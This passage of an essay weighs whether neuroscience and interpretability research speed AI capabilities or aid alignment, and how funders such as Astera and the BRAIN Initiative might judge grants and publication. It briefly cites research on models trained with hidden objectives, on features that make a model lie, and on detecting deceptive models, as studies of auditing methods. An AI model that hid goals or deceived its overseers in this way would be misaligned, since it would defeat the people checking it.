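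Recording from the transistors was just as misleading, because the activity of some closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen even though they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis that reduced all the activity to six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of this revealed the explanation an engineering student would give, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

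The study matters for AI because Jonas and Kording could measure everything, as interpretability researchers can, and that was not enough to explain how the system worked. Suppose removing a feature stops a model from lying in a test. The feature might represent deception, or it might track who knows what, which that lie required. In the second case, removing it would make the model worse at understanding people and might leave it able to tell other lies.

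The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI researchers can control what a model processes. They can write thousands of prompts that differ in a single detail, whereas Jonas and Kording could not choose which instructions the chip ran. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been far more informative with that control. AI researchers also may not need a full explanation, since the probe for harmful requests worked without one.

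Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. AI researchers can build such systems. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked investigators to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but searching the model's training data by meaning was a good substitute. Without that comparison, the autoencoders would have looked more valuable than they were.

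### Has interpretability made AI more capable?

In at least one documented case, research into how transformers work internally helped people design a new architecture. Anthropic researchers described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Ms". In December 2022, the designers of an architecture called H3 used small tests based on this finding to find weaknesses in a rival to the transformer, and then designed layers that could pass the tests.

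A transformer compares every word in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples that part of the work. H3 matters as a rival because it avoids most of this work. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the episode, describes H3 as unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer, but treats the episode as a reason to give more weight to the risks of publishing. H3 also contributed to Mamba, a 2023 architecture that several companies have since combined with transformers in released models.

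The counterfactual effect was probably small, since engineers could have noticed from the rival's mistakes that it was bad at recalling earlier text. We should also expect occasional successes of this kind, because a tool that shows why a network fails helps anyone trying to improve it. Smith and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that the harmful requests in their data were formatted differently from the harmless ones, for example in whether they ended in brackets. A developer could use the same method to clean the training data for any product.

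Some interpretability research produces designs that might slow the growth of capabilities if developers adopted them. Researchers can make networks easier to read by limiting how many connections or neurons they use, but these limits also make it hard to train a leading model, so few developers are likely to adopt such designs.

### Publishing the results

People who favour caution argue that basic findings about how networks work suggest ways to improve them, and that nobody can take a finding back once it is public. Most ideas for better architectures fail at larger scale, so a record of harmless papers is weak evidence of safety, and a single success could outweigh many of them. Publishing also carries some risk of misuse. Jørgensen and Hansen note that steering might bring out dangerous abilities in models that anyone can download, although they think ordinary fine-tuning already poses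 a greater risk.

The main argument for openness is that outsiders can find flaws in the tools. Google released its Gemma models with a large collection of sparse autoencoders for them. Much of the evidence above that these tools work less well than hoped comes from people who used that release. A company that kept its tools secret might have gone on trusting them. Secrecy would also limit the benefit for alignment, since a method for detecting deception only protects people from deceptive models if the developers of those models use it.

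Anthropic has taken a middle course, weighing the risks of each release and formally reviewing difficult cases. This seems sensible because the risk varies so much. Probes, audits and failed methods are nearly always safe to publish. An explanation of what gives transformers an important ability deserves more scrutiny, especially if it comes with a simple test that engineers could use to improve a rival design.

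### Using the tools on brains

Mineault and colleagues think too few people have tried taking AI interpretability tools back to neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes one attempt, in which researchers put a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. They used it to look for interpretable patterns in what the transformer had learned. Researchers could also try ablation and patching on a digital twin of an animal's brain, then repeat only the most informative experiments on the animal.

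If this works, it could speed up every field discussed so far, including cortex research, which favours capabilities. The tools reveal much more about what a network represents than about the rule it learned by, so they may be less useful for finding the cortex's learning rule than for finding Byrnes's person signal. As with wiring maps, a funder should judge such a project by the part of the brain it studies.

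### Fund the analysis of AI systems directly

Interpretability helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Its benefits for capabilities have been occasional and easy to get in other ways, while checking whether a system is deceiving people is central to alignment and hard to do from behaviour alone. The size of the benefit to alignment is much less certain, because the most ambitious tools have repeatedly performed worse than prompting, probes and reading transcripts.

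New experiments on brains would add little to the study of AI systems' internals. AI researchers already have the most useful methods, and artificial networks are cheaper and easier to study than animals. A funder with money for neuroscience could do more good by paying neuroscientists to work on AI systems, where their experience of being misled by their own data would be valuable. In the best projects, researchers would hide a known goal or mechanism in a network, ask investigators to find it, and compare the results of those who can see inside the network with those who have only the transcripts and training data.

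## Whether brain research still affects AI that is not modelled on the brain

Earlier estimates of how brain research affects capabilities and alignment were based on a one in ten chance that powerful AI will be brain-like. Byrnes puts the chance that people eventually build something sufficiently brain-like well above one half. Someone who expects language models to improve until they can do anything a person can would put it close to zero and conclude that most brain research has almost no effect on capabilities or alignment.

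### How AI moved away from neuroscience

Language models run on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its artificial neurons are an old idea from biology, but its distinctive part, *attention*, came from work on machine translation. Attention scores how relevant the other words in a text are to the current one, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those words in those proportions. In "The kettle was empty, so Amir filled it", the word "it" might take 0.8 of its information from "kettle". Zador and colleagues trace attention to the cortex's need to devote limited resources to whatever matters most. But attention doesn't reduce computation in a standard transformer, which compares all the words before it calculates which ones matter.

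Patel (2023), in *Neuroscience → AI*, explains the separation with the "bitter lesson" that Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of TD learning, drew from the history of AI in 2019. Sutton argued that researchers keep building ideas about how people think into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning. The Vision Transformer fits this pattern. It dropped the local connections that the cat experiments had inspired and, once trained on enough images, did as well as or better than networks that kept them.

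Patel worked on MICrONS, a US government project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex partly to improve machine learning, and he asks why it didn't have a bigger impact on AI. He accepts borrowing ideas from neuroscience, because engineers can test them cheaply in software. But he doubts that expensive new brain experiments will benefit AI, and wants grant panels to be far more sceptical of applicants who promise such benefits.

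The bitter lesson is a stronger argument against some fields than others. Sutton argued against building in human knowledge by hand, such as which features to look for in an image. A learning rule is a general method, so if the cortex had a better one than backpropagation, and its results kept improving with more computing power, using it would follow Sutton's advice.

Neuroscience also has trouble keeping up. The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues gives these doubling times, from which the growth over five years follows:

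| | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Recording neurons with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2-fold |
| Recording neurons with imaging | 1.6 years | 9-fold |
| Computing power for AI | 6 to 10 months | 64- to 1,024-fold |

These rates matter most for proposals to train AI on large amounts of brain data. They matter less for ideas from neuroscience, which may need very little data. For example, Hubel and Wiesel recorded only 303 cells in the study on which Fukushima based his network.

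Nobody seems to have counted how often AI papers cite neuroscience, but related studies suggest that AI researchers rarely cite distant fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) analyses 573,126 citations among papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. From 2022 to 2024, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, and cited the other two less often than expected. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) also finds that language-processing research increasingly cites itself. In the other direction, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports that AI-related papers spread less widely through neuroscience than other papers do. However, citations can miss influence. DeepMind's 2013 Atari paper cited engineers for experience replay, which the company's researchers later credited to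 theories of the brain.

### The case that AI will need the brain again

Zador and colleagues expect the separation to end. They point out that perceptrons (early learning machines made of artificial neurons), convolutional networks and transformers each did things earlier designs could not, and that none came from making the previous design bigger. They say these ideas came from academic research, mostly with help from neuroscience, and they expect the next one to come about the same way. Neuroscience contributed to the first two, but convolutional networks were developed largely outside universities, starting with Fukushima's work at a broadcaster. The transformer, the most recent of the three and the most important today, came from a company, and neuroscience contributed little to it.

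They also list three weaknesses that they don't expect larger models to fix. One is the lack of continual learning, discussed earlier. Another is clumsiness in the physical world. In May 2026 they wrote that no existing system could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They recommend copying the brain's layered control of movement. For example, one reflex keeps your eyes steady when your head moves, and it acts within about 10 milliseconds. When new glasses make the reflex slightly wrong, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days. A robot could have fast, simple safety reflexes that engineers can verify, with a slower system above them that keeps learning.

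The third weakness is inefficiency. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. That much electricity would power one brain for about 285,000 years. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a company can copy a trained model for millions of users, while every person has to learn from scratch. The gap in how much data each needs is harder to dismiss. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in August that babies still learn language far more efficiently than language models do.

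Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, still holds that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. But he now describes the limits of those models differently. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regretted using the word "plateau" and wrote that language models might keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. He compared them to chess programs, which aren't going to take over the world even though each new version of Stockfish crushes the last. His example of something language models can't do is found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

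This prediction is harder to refute than a prediction that language models will plateau. Whenever they master something new, a defender can reply that other abilities are the important ones. The company example is useful because it commits him to a test that a language model could one day pass.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026),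 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves were less certain.

AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

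The prediction that language models would soon stop improving was therefore wrong. The claim in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that they had made no progress on planning or reliability was also wrong. If a 27-hour task has a hundred steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that finishes such tasks half the time must succeed at each step more than 99 per cent of the time.

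The same post's doubts about continual learning and data efficiency have held up better. Models are also weaker at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities, but still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts give task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

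*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers surveyed in March 2025 thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning as well as bigger models, so if they reach AGI, people may disagree about whether "current approaches" produced it.

This progress makes it more likely that descendants of language models will become powerful before anyone works out how the cortex learns. But language models still lack some abilities that brains have and engineers would value highly, such as learning from little data. Developers might therefore add one part of the brain's design to a language model.

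### Three ways powerful AI could arrive

| What arrives first | Fields that still affect capabilities | Fields that still affect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants of language models | Almost none | Methods for looking inside AI systems |
| Brain-like AGI | Cortical learning, memory, maps and working models of the cortex | Social instincts, maps of the steering subsystem |
| A merger of the two | Memory, learning from few examples | Methods for looking inside AI systems, and perhaps social instincts |

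If the first AGI descends from language models, engineers will have closed the remaining gaps themselves, so research on the cortex will have done no harm and research on the hypothalamus little good. Brain-like AGI might follow. If the earlier systems are trustworthy, they could study the steering subsystem much faster than today's laboratories can.

If brain-like AGI arrives first, it may arrive suddenly. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes finds this much more plausible than most safety researchers do. There would be no time to start studying social instincts then, so that research would have to be finished already. The research would be useful even if the team had never read a neuroscience paper, because Byrnes's definition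 of brain-like AGI includes systems whose designers reinvented the brain's methods. In that case, neuroscience would have helped alignment without speeding up capabilities.

A single finding could do most for capabilities in a merger. A company with a capable language model already has the data centres, training data and customers. If the model lacked only a good way to keep learning, the company could use a discovery about memory almost immediately, whereas a company building a whole brain-like system would still need the other parts. Interpretability researchers would have to cope with a model that kept changing. Byrnes's work on social instincts would matter if the merged system got its goals mainly from rewards instead of from imitating human text.

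These possibilities affect the earlier test for mapping projects in an unexpected way. If x is the speed-up in months for understanding the steering circuits, y is the speed-up for the cortical algorithm, and p is the chance of brain-like AGI, a project passes the test when

0.2 × p × x > p × y

Here 0.2 is the guessed chance that developers would use the steering circuits. p cancels out, leaving x > 5y as before. Raising p from 10 to 60 per cent makes the project's effect six times as large but doesn't change whether it helps or harms.

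Mergers do change that. Let m be the chance of a merger that uses the cortical algorithm but not the steering circuits. The right-hand side becomes (p + m) × y. If p is 10 per cent and m is 15 per cent, x has to be more than 12.5 times y. Reinvention lowers the required ratio. If there were no mergers, and engineers would find the algorithm without neuroscience in half the brain-like cases, x would need to be only 2.5 times y. A funder deciding whether to support a whole-brain map should therefore think less about how likely brain-like AGI is and more about whether a language model could use one part of the brain's design without the rest.

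### When AI does the neuroscience

Hubel and Wiesel's findings took 18 years to reach Fukushima's network and 50 to reach the ImageNet winner. Zador and colleagues blame such delays partly on how researchers are trained, because few engineers understand neuroscience and few neuroscientists can turn their findings into something an engineer could build. AI systems that know both fields could search the literature for useful ideas and test them in software. A finding about memory that looks harmless because nobody would use it for a decade might then reach a product within months. The same applies to already published papers, which no funder can take back.

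AI could also make each new finding matter less, because other laboratories could use AI to make the same discovery soon afterwards.

Animal experiments will be harder to speed up. Suppose a project needs 12 months of experiments and 12 months of analysis. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the project still takes 13.2 months. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more generally that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress. He expects people to remain a bottleneck for work that is hard to specify, and he worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas.

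This help may favour the wrong part of neuroscience. An AI system can test a proposed learning rule by training a network with it and measuring the accuracy, but testing a theory of sympathy requires new recordings from animals and a lot of judgement about what they mean. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that this may not hold for tasks whose answers are hard to check. AI could therefore widen the lead that research on the learning subsystem already has over research on the steering subsystem. Proofreading wiring maps is an exception, since better software would help with the hypothalamus as much as with the cortex.

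A funder who cares about social instincts thus has a reason to pay for slow animal experiments now instead of waiting for AI to make them cheaper. But the experiments need to finish in time to affect the first powerful AI systems. If those systems were 60 months away, doubling the rate of progress would make them 30 months away. Zador and colleagues think a rough working model of a mouse brain is feasible within five years, and they plan for a primate model in ten and a human one in twenty. If powerful AI arrives in 30 months, all three could come too late.

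### Strong AI within more developers' reach

The safety margin measures when powerful AI arrives, but not how many people can build it. In a 2024 paper, Michael Bain and Allan McCay proposed that neuroscience could increase that number, an effect they called the *neural democratisation* of AI. In McCay's (2026) summary, better devices for recording the brain would produce more data and so better models of the brain. AI researchers could use these models to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to build leading AI systems, and governments would find these systems harder to regulate.

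Suppose a leading model costs $300 million to train, and a finding about the brain makes training a hundred times as efficient. The leading companies could use the finding to train a much stronger model for the same $300 million, so they might well keep their lead. But a model similar to their earlier one would now cost $3 million, which many universities and small companies could afford.

This matters for alignment because a safety method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of skipping it, the chance that at least one skips it is about 19 per cent with four developers and 87 per cent with forty. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an extreme case, in which a system needs so little computing power that it could come from almost anywhere.

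McCay leaves open whether brain research will advance AI in this way, and whether brain-inspired designs might bring safety benefits that offset the risk. He cites a 2026 experiment that used recordings of people's brain waves to adjust a transformer's attention and improve its performance. That method requires a person wearing electrodes, so it does little to make training cheaper. Companies like Flourish, which aims directly at efficiency, are a better test of the idea.

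Zador and colleagues count wider access as a benefit, because the cost of training now concentrates AI in a few private organisations. That concern is reasonable, since those organisations could misuse their power. Whether wider access is better overall depends on the safety methods. Small developers will have little reason to skip methods that are public and cheap to use. But if the methods make a system slower or less useful, some may skip them, and a finding that makes AI more efficient could then add danger beyond making advanced AI arrive sooner.

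## How funders can tell which way a project leans

The Astera Institute, a California non-profit, pays for research that could bring brain-like AGI closer and for research meant to make it safe. Many other funders support brain research for medical reasons and may never think about AI. Any of these funders can affect the safety margin. To judge how, they need to ask what a particular grant would add, because a field's general lean can be a poor guide.

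### Who pays, and for what

Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons, look for a code that builds perceptions out of simple elements, and test it by writing new patterns into the brain. Astera hopes this will lead to better artificial sight for blind people, a theory of conscious experience, and new ways to build and steer AI.

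Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion for the coming decade to accelerate AGI that is "safe, efficient and aligned". He did not say whether this includes the $600 million. The new division will work on continual learning, on assigning credit when rewards are rare, and on memory. All three lean towards capabilities, for the reasons given in earlier sections. On safety, McCaleb argues that today's AI systems are hard to interpret and may not keep their goals in new circumstances, while brain-based ones could think and perceive more like people. That might make them easier to understand, but a system that thinks like a person can still have the wrong goals.

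Astera also supports alignment work. It has funded Byrnes since August 2022, and its *AI Safety* describes support for Simplex, a group developing a theory of how networks organise information internally.

The US government's BRAIN Initiative funds research on every part of the brain, mostly for medicine. Its budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. After two years of cuts, it recovered to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's newsletter *February 2026*. But $195 million of that comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, whose funding ends with the 2026 fiscal year. If Congress doesn't replace that money, the budget will fall to about $234 million. In the letter The Transmitter covered, 150 organisations asked for $468 million.

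Two smaller funders explicitly connect neuroscience with AI safety. The Amaranth Foundation released the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, who want researchers to pursue all seven of its proposals in parallel and to invest in better ways of recording from brains. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, invites proposals on brain-inspired AI, on adjusting models to match brain activity, and on devices that connect brains to computers. Granted AI, a grant directory, lists awards of $10,000 to $100,000 in Foresight's programme for AI in science and safety.

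### How uneven the spending is

| Source of money | Amount | Average per year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera's AGI division | Over $1 billion | Over $100 million | Brain-inspired AI |
| Astera's neuroscience programme | Over $600 million | Over $60 million | Perception and the neural code |
| Investors in Flourish | $500 million | | The cortical algorithm |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2026 | $429 million | $429 million | The whole brain |
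| Funders of alignment research unrelated to language models | | Under $1.5 million | Several topics, including social instincts |

The last row is a rough estimate by Byrnes. He cites a tally of about $150 million a year for all AI safety research and guesses that well under 1 per cent of it goes to technical alignment work that isn't about language models. On these figures, Astera's AGI division spends more than 60 times as much as all funders of such work combined.

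The comparison exaggerates the funding gap between the cortex and the steering circuits, because most research on the hypothalamus is labelled as medical. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the BRAIN Initiative's budget goes to each part of the brain. Some of the money reported in The Transmitter's *Private initiative invests $450 million in autism research* (2026) may also fund studies of social circuits, although the programme's purpose is to develop treatments. And much of Tsao's work is about how the brain represents objects, which is not closely tied to finding a learning rule. We can be fairly confident that people who want to build AGI are spending far more on brain research than people who want to make it safe, but the ratio of spending on the cortex to spending on the steering circuits could be anywhere from modest to enormous.

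### What one more grant changes

Suppose 50 laboratories together bring the discovery of the cortical algorithm forward by 50 months, an average of one month each. Because their work overlaps, a 51st might bring it forward by only another three days. This crowding reduces both the harm from one more cortex laboratory and the benefit from one more laboratory studying mating circuits in mice. It matters much less for a question that hardly anyone studies, such as how a learned concept comes to control an innate reward.

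Tools are an exception. If 20 well-funded teams need a better way to record from neurons, a method that saves each team a month has a large effect because the field is crowded. Astera's *Residency*, a call for applicants, asks for such methods, preferably ones that other laboratories can easily adopt. A funder who considers a recording tool neutral should check which teams need it.

A grant may also pay for something that would have happened anyway. If the BRAIN Initiative was going to fund a study and a foundation funds it first, the foundation has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the money it saves. This will be less common if the initiative's budget falls in 2027. A cortex researcher who loses a public grant may be able to turn to Astera or Flourish, but someone who studies the steering circuits behind vole friendships probably can't. Private money for steering circuits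 is therefore becoming harder to replace.

Grants can also move people between fields. If a cortex researcher with a talent for algorithms takes a grant to work on the hypothalamus, cortex research slows a little and hypothalamus research speeds up.

A finding equally useful to capabilities and alignment will still favour whichever side uses it first. Astera's neuroscientists and AGI engineers work closely together so that experiments can shape designs quickly, whereas a finding from an ordinary university laboratory might take years to reach an engineer. The Allen Institute's *Developing AI models that learn like a real brain* (2026) describes a researcher already using the map of mouse cortex to change how machines learn. Few alignment researchers know enough neuroscience to do the equivalent with a map of the hypothalamus, so teaching some of them neuroscience might be worth more than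 the next dataset.

### Three grants compared

The earlier formulas for maps and mergers also work for individual grants. As before, x and y are the months by which a grant brings forward an understanding of the steering circuits and of the cortical algorithm, p is the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, and m is the chance of a merger that uses only the cortical algorithm. With the same one in five chance that developers use the steering circuits,

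a = 0.2 × p × x

c = (p + m) × y

Every number here is invented. To begin with, p is 10 per cent and m is zero. The cortex grant would bring its discovery forward by 2 months if nobody else were close to making it, but there is a three in four chance that another laboratory would make it at the same time, so y is 0.5.

| Grant | x | y | a | c | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cortical learning rule | 0 months | 0.5 months | 0 days | 1.5 days | −1.5 days |
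| A social circuit in the hypothalamus | 4 months | 0.1 months | 2.4 days | 0.3 days | +2.1 days |
| A whole-mouse connectome | 8 months | 1 month | 4.8 days | 3.0 days | +1.8 days |

The connectome's result is the easiest to reverse. If the chance of a merger, m, is 10 per cent instead of zero, c doubles to 6 days and the margin shrinks by 1.2 days. The grant becomes harmful if m is above 6 per cent. Once mergers are possible, p also starts to matter. With m at 10 per cent, the connectome helps only if p is above about 17 per cent, so someone who expects brain-like AGI has more reason to fund it than someone who expects AGI to come from language models that borrow a little from the cortex.

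With the same change, the hypothalamus grant still has a benefit of 1.8 days. Its result depends more on x. If the grant were for one more mating circuit in a crowded field, x might be only 0.4 months, and the grant would do slight harm. It would also do harm if the chance of developers using the steering circuits were below 1 in 40, or if the circuit turned out to control curiosity, which could raise y considerably.

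More competition reduces the cortex grant's harm towards zero but doesn't make the grant beneficial. The grant could become beneficial if learning rules affect which goals a system acquires. It would help more than it harmed, at least without mergers, if knowing the rule would bring alignment methods forward by more than half a month in a world where brain-like AGI comes first.

Funders can also compare projects by margin per dollar. If the hypothalamus grant costs $2 million, it yields about a day of margin per million dollars. The connectome yields about 0.06 of a day per million at the $30 million per brain that Marblestone and Payne budget for. That comparison is fair only if the connectome's x already includes the effect of later studies that would use the map, and that effect is very hard to guess. Still, a funder with a small budget should probably start with the hypothalamus circuit.

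These effects are tiny, and different guesses would give different answers. The exercise is mainly useful for finding which guess needs more work. For the connectome, that is the chance of a merger.

### Changing a project instead of rejecting it

Restricting the connectome to the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring regions might keep three-quarters of its x and only a tenth of its y. That would raise the benefit from 1.8 to 3.3 days, or to 3 days with a 10 per cent chance of a merger. But Byrnes's thought assessors get much of their input from the cortex, so a partial map would show where their outputs go but not where all their inputs come from.

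The choice of species affects how much a project helps alignment more than how much it speeds up capabilities. If mammals share a cortical algorithm, engineers could learn it as easily from a mouse as from a vole. Social instincts vary much more between species, and Byrnes worries that even chimpanzees' may differ from people's in important ways. A funder can therefore improve a project by choosing animals whose social behaviour is relevant to alignment, without teaching engineers much more than they could learn from mice.

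Marblestone and Payne's schedule could be safer. Because the male mouse's wiring comes out before the reward-circuit labels, people interested in the cortex would have a head start of up to a year over those interested in reward. The team could label the reward circuits first, or release everything together. Medical researchers would wait longer for part of the data, but the delay probably wouldn't outweigh the benefit.

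Involving alignment researchers at the start rather than in the fourth year would also be better, because they could then influence which molecules the team labels. The final year would include a workshop with US defence and intelligence research agencies to plan medical treatments and brain-inspired computer chips. Marblestone and Payne suggest that such chips could reduce the energy use of data centres, which would benefit capabilities. A foundation that funds the map for safety reasons could reasonably ask the team to leave the chips out.

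Conditions like these work better when the scientists share the funder's aim. Byrnes tried to find projects that would satisfy a conventional funder and also help with AI safety, and he concluded that such compromises are much worse than they look. A medical laboratory that adds a paragraph about alignment to its application may do excellent medical research that doesn't help alignment.

### Whether to publish

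Astera wants to publish nearly everything. Its neuroscience programme is sharing data, code and methods as it produces them, because Astera considers the work "too consequential to lock behind closed doors" and would be delighted if others built on it. McCaleb likewise thinks many people working on AGI will make better progress than a few who keep their insights to themselves.

The strongest reason to publish is medical. Marblestone and Payne suggest that autism, schizophrenia and depression may involve subtle differences in long-range wiring in brains whose overall anatomy looks normal. A public map of healthy wiring would give everyone who studies these conditions a baseline, and no drug company has much reason to pay for one alone. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

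Research on social instincts in particular needs to be published. Byrnes imagines developers of brain-like AGI who find that their usual reward functions no longer work and search the literature for better ones. They can only use published research, so keeping this work secret would remove nearly all of its safety benefit.

The case for restraint is much stronger for findings about how the cortex learns. If others build on these findings and reach AGI sooner, as Astera hopes, c goes up. Astera also wants to publish results in forms that AI systems can use easily, which could shorten the delay between a discovery about the brain and a product. Its call for applicants gives the example of a system that would use AI to develop and test models of the *cortical column*, a small unit that many neuroscientists think repeats across the cortex. Releasing a successful model of that kind would call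 for much more caution than releasing pictures of neurons.

Secrecy achieves less in a crowded field, and a cortex grant does less harm there, because other groups would probably reach the same result anyway. Keeping a result secret is most valuable when it is unexpected and nobody else is close to it, especially if it already works in a large artificial network.

Under a sensible policy, laboratories would publish anatomy, disease research and findings about social instincts by default, but someone outside the laboratory would review any learning rule, or any method for turning a map into a working network, before release. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics might do more good than harm if researchers don't try to work out how the brain learns. Astera already negotiates exceptions to openness for applicants with commercial interests,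 so it could make exceptions for safety too.

### No funder has published a full test

No funder is known to have adopted a test that compares a project's effects on alignment and capabilities. Astera comes closest in practice. It continually assesses potential harms and considers the implications of releasing code or results, but it has not published its criteria. *Sharpening Astera's focus*, by the institute's founders (McCaleb and Chou, 2026), describes semi-independent divisions whose leaders have the authority of a chief executive. If those leaders also judge the risks, the people who most want a result to succeed will decide whether to release it.

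Foresight requires applicants to show a clear path towards safer AI, but its published criteria include nothing about how much a project might speed up AI capabilities. It invites "lo-fi" brain emulations, which imitate human thinking without copying the brain's full structure and so resemble the partial emulations that worry Benson-Tilsen. Some of these projects may be harmless or helpful, but Foresight can't identify them using these criteria. The roadmap that Amaranth released does take capabilities into account, but only as a loose preference when choosing between broad proposals.

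One reason for the gap may be that experts disagree so much. Byrnes writes that practically everyone working towards safe AGI thinks many of the others have projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. A funder could use this disagreement by asking two people with opposite views, such as Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen, to estimate x and y for the same project. If both expect it to help, the grant is fairly safe. If they disagree, their reasons will show which part of the project to change.

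Funders could also learn from their past grants. They can find out who first used a dataset or method, and for what, even though they can't observe a or c. If a foundation discovered that AI developers had used most of its cortex data but no alignment researcher had opened its hypothalamus data, it would know to spend its next grant differently.
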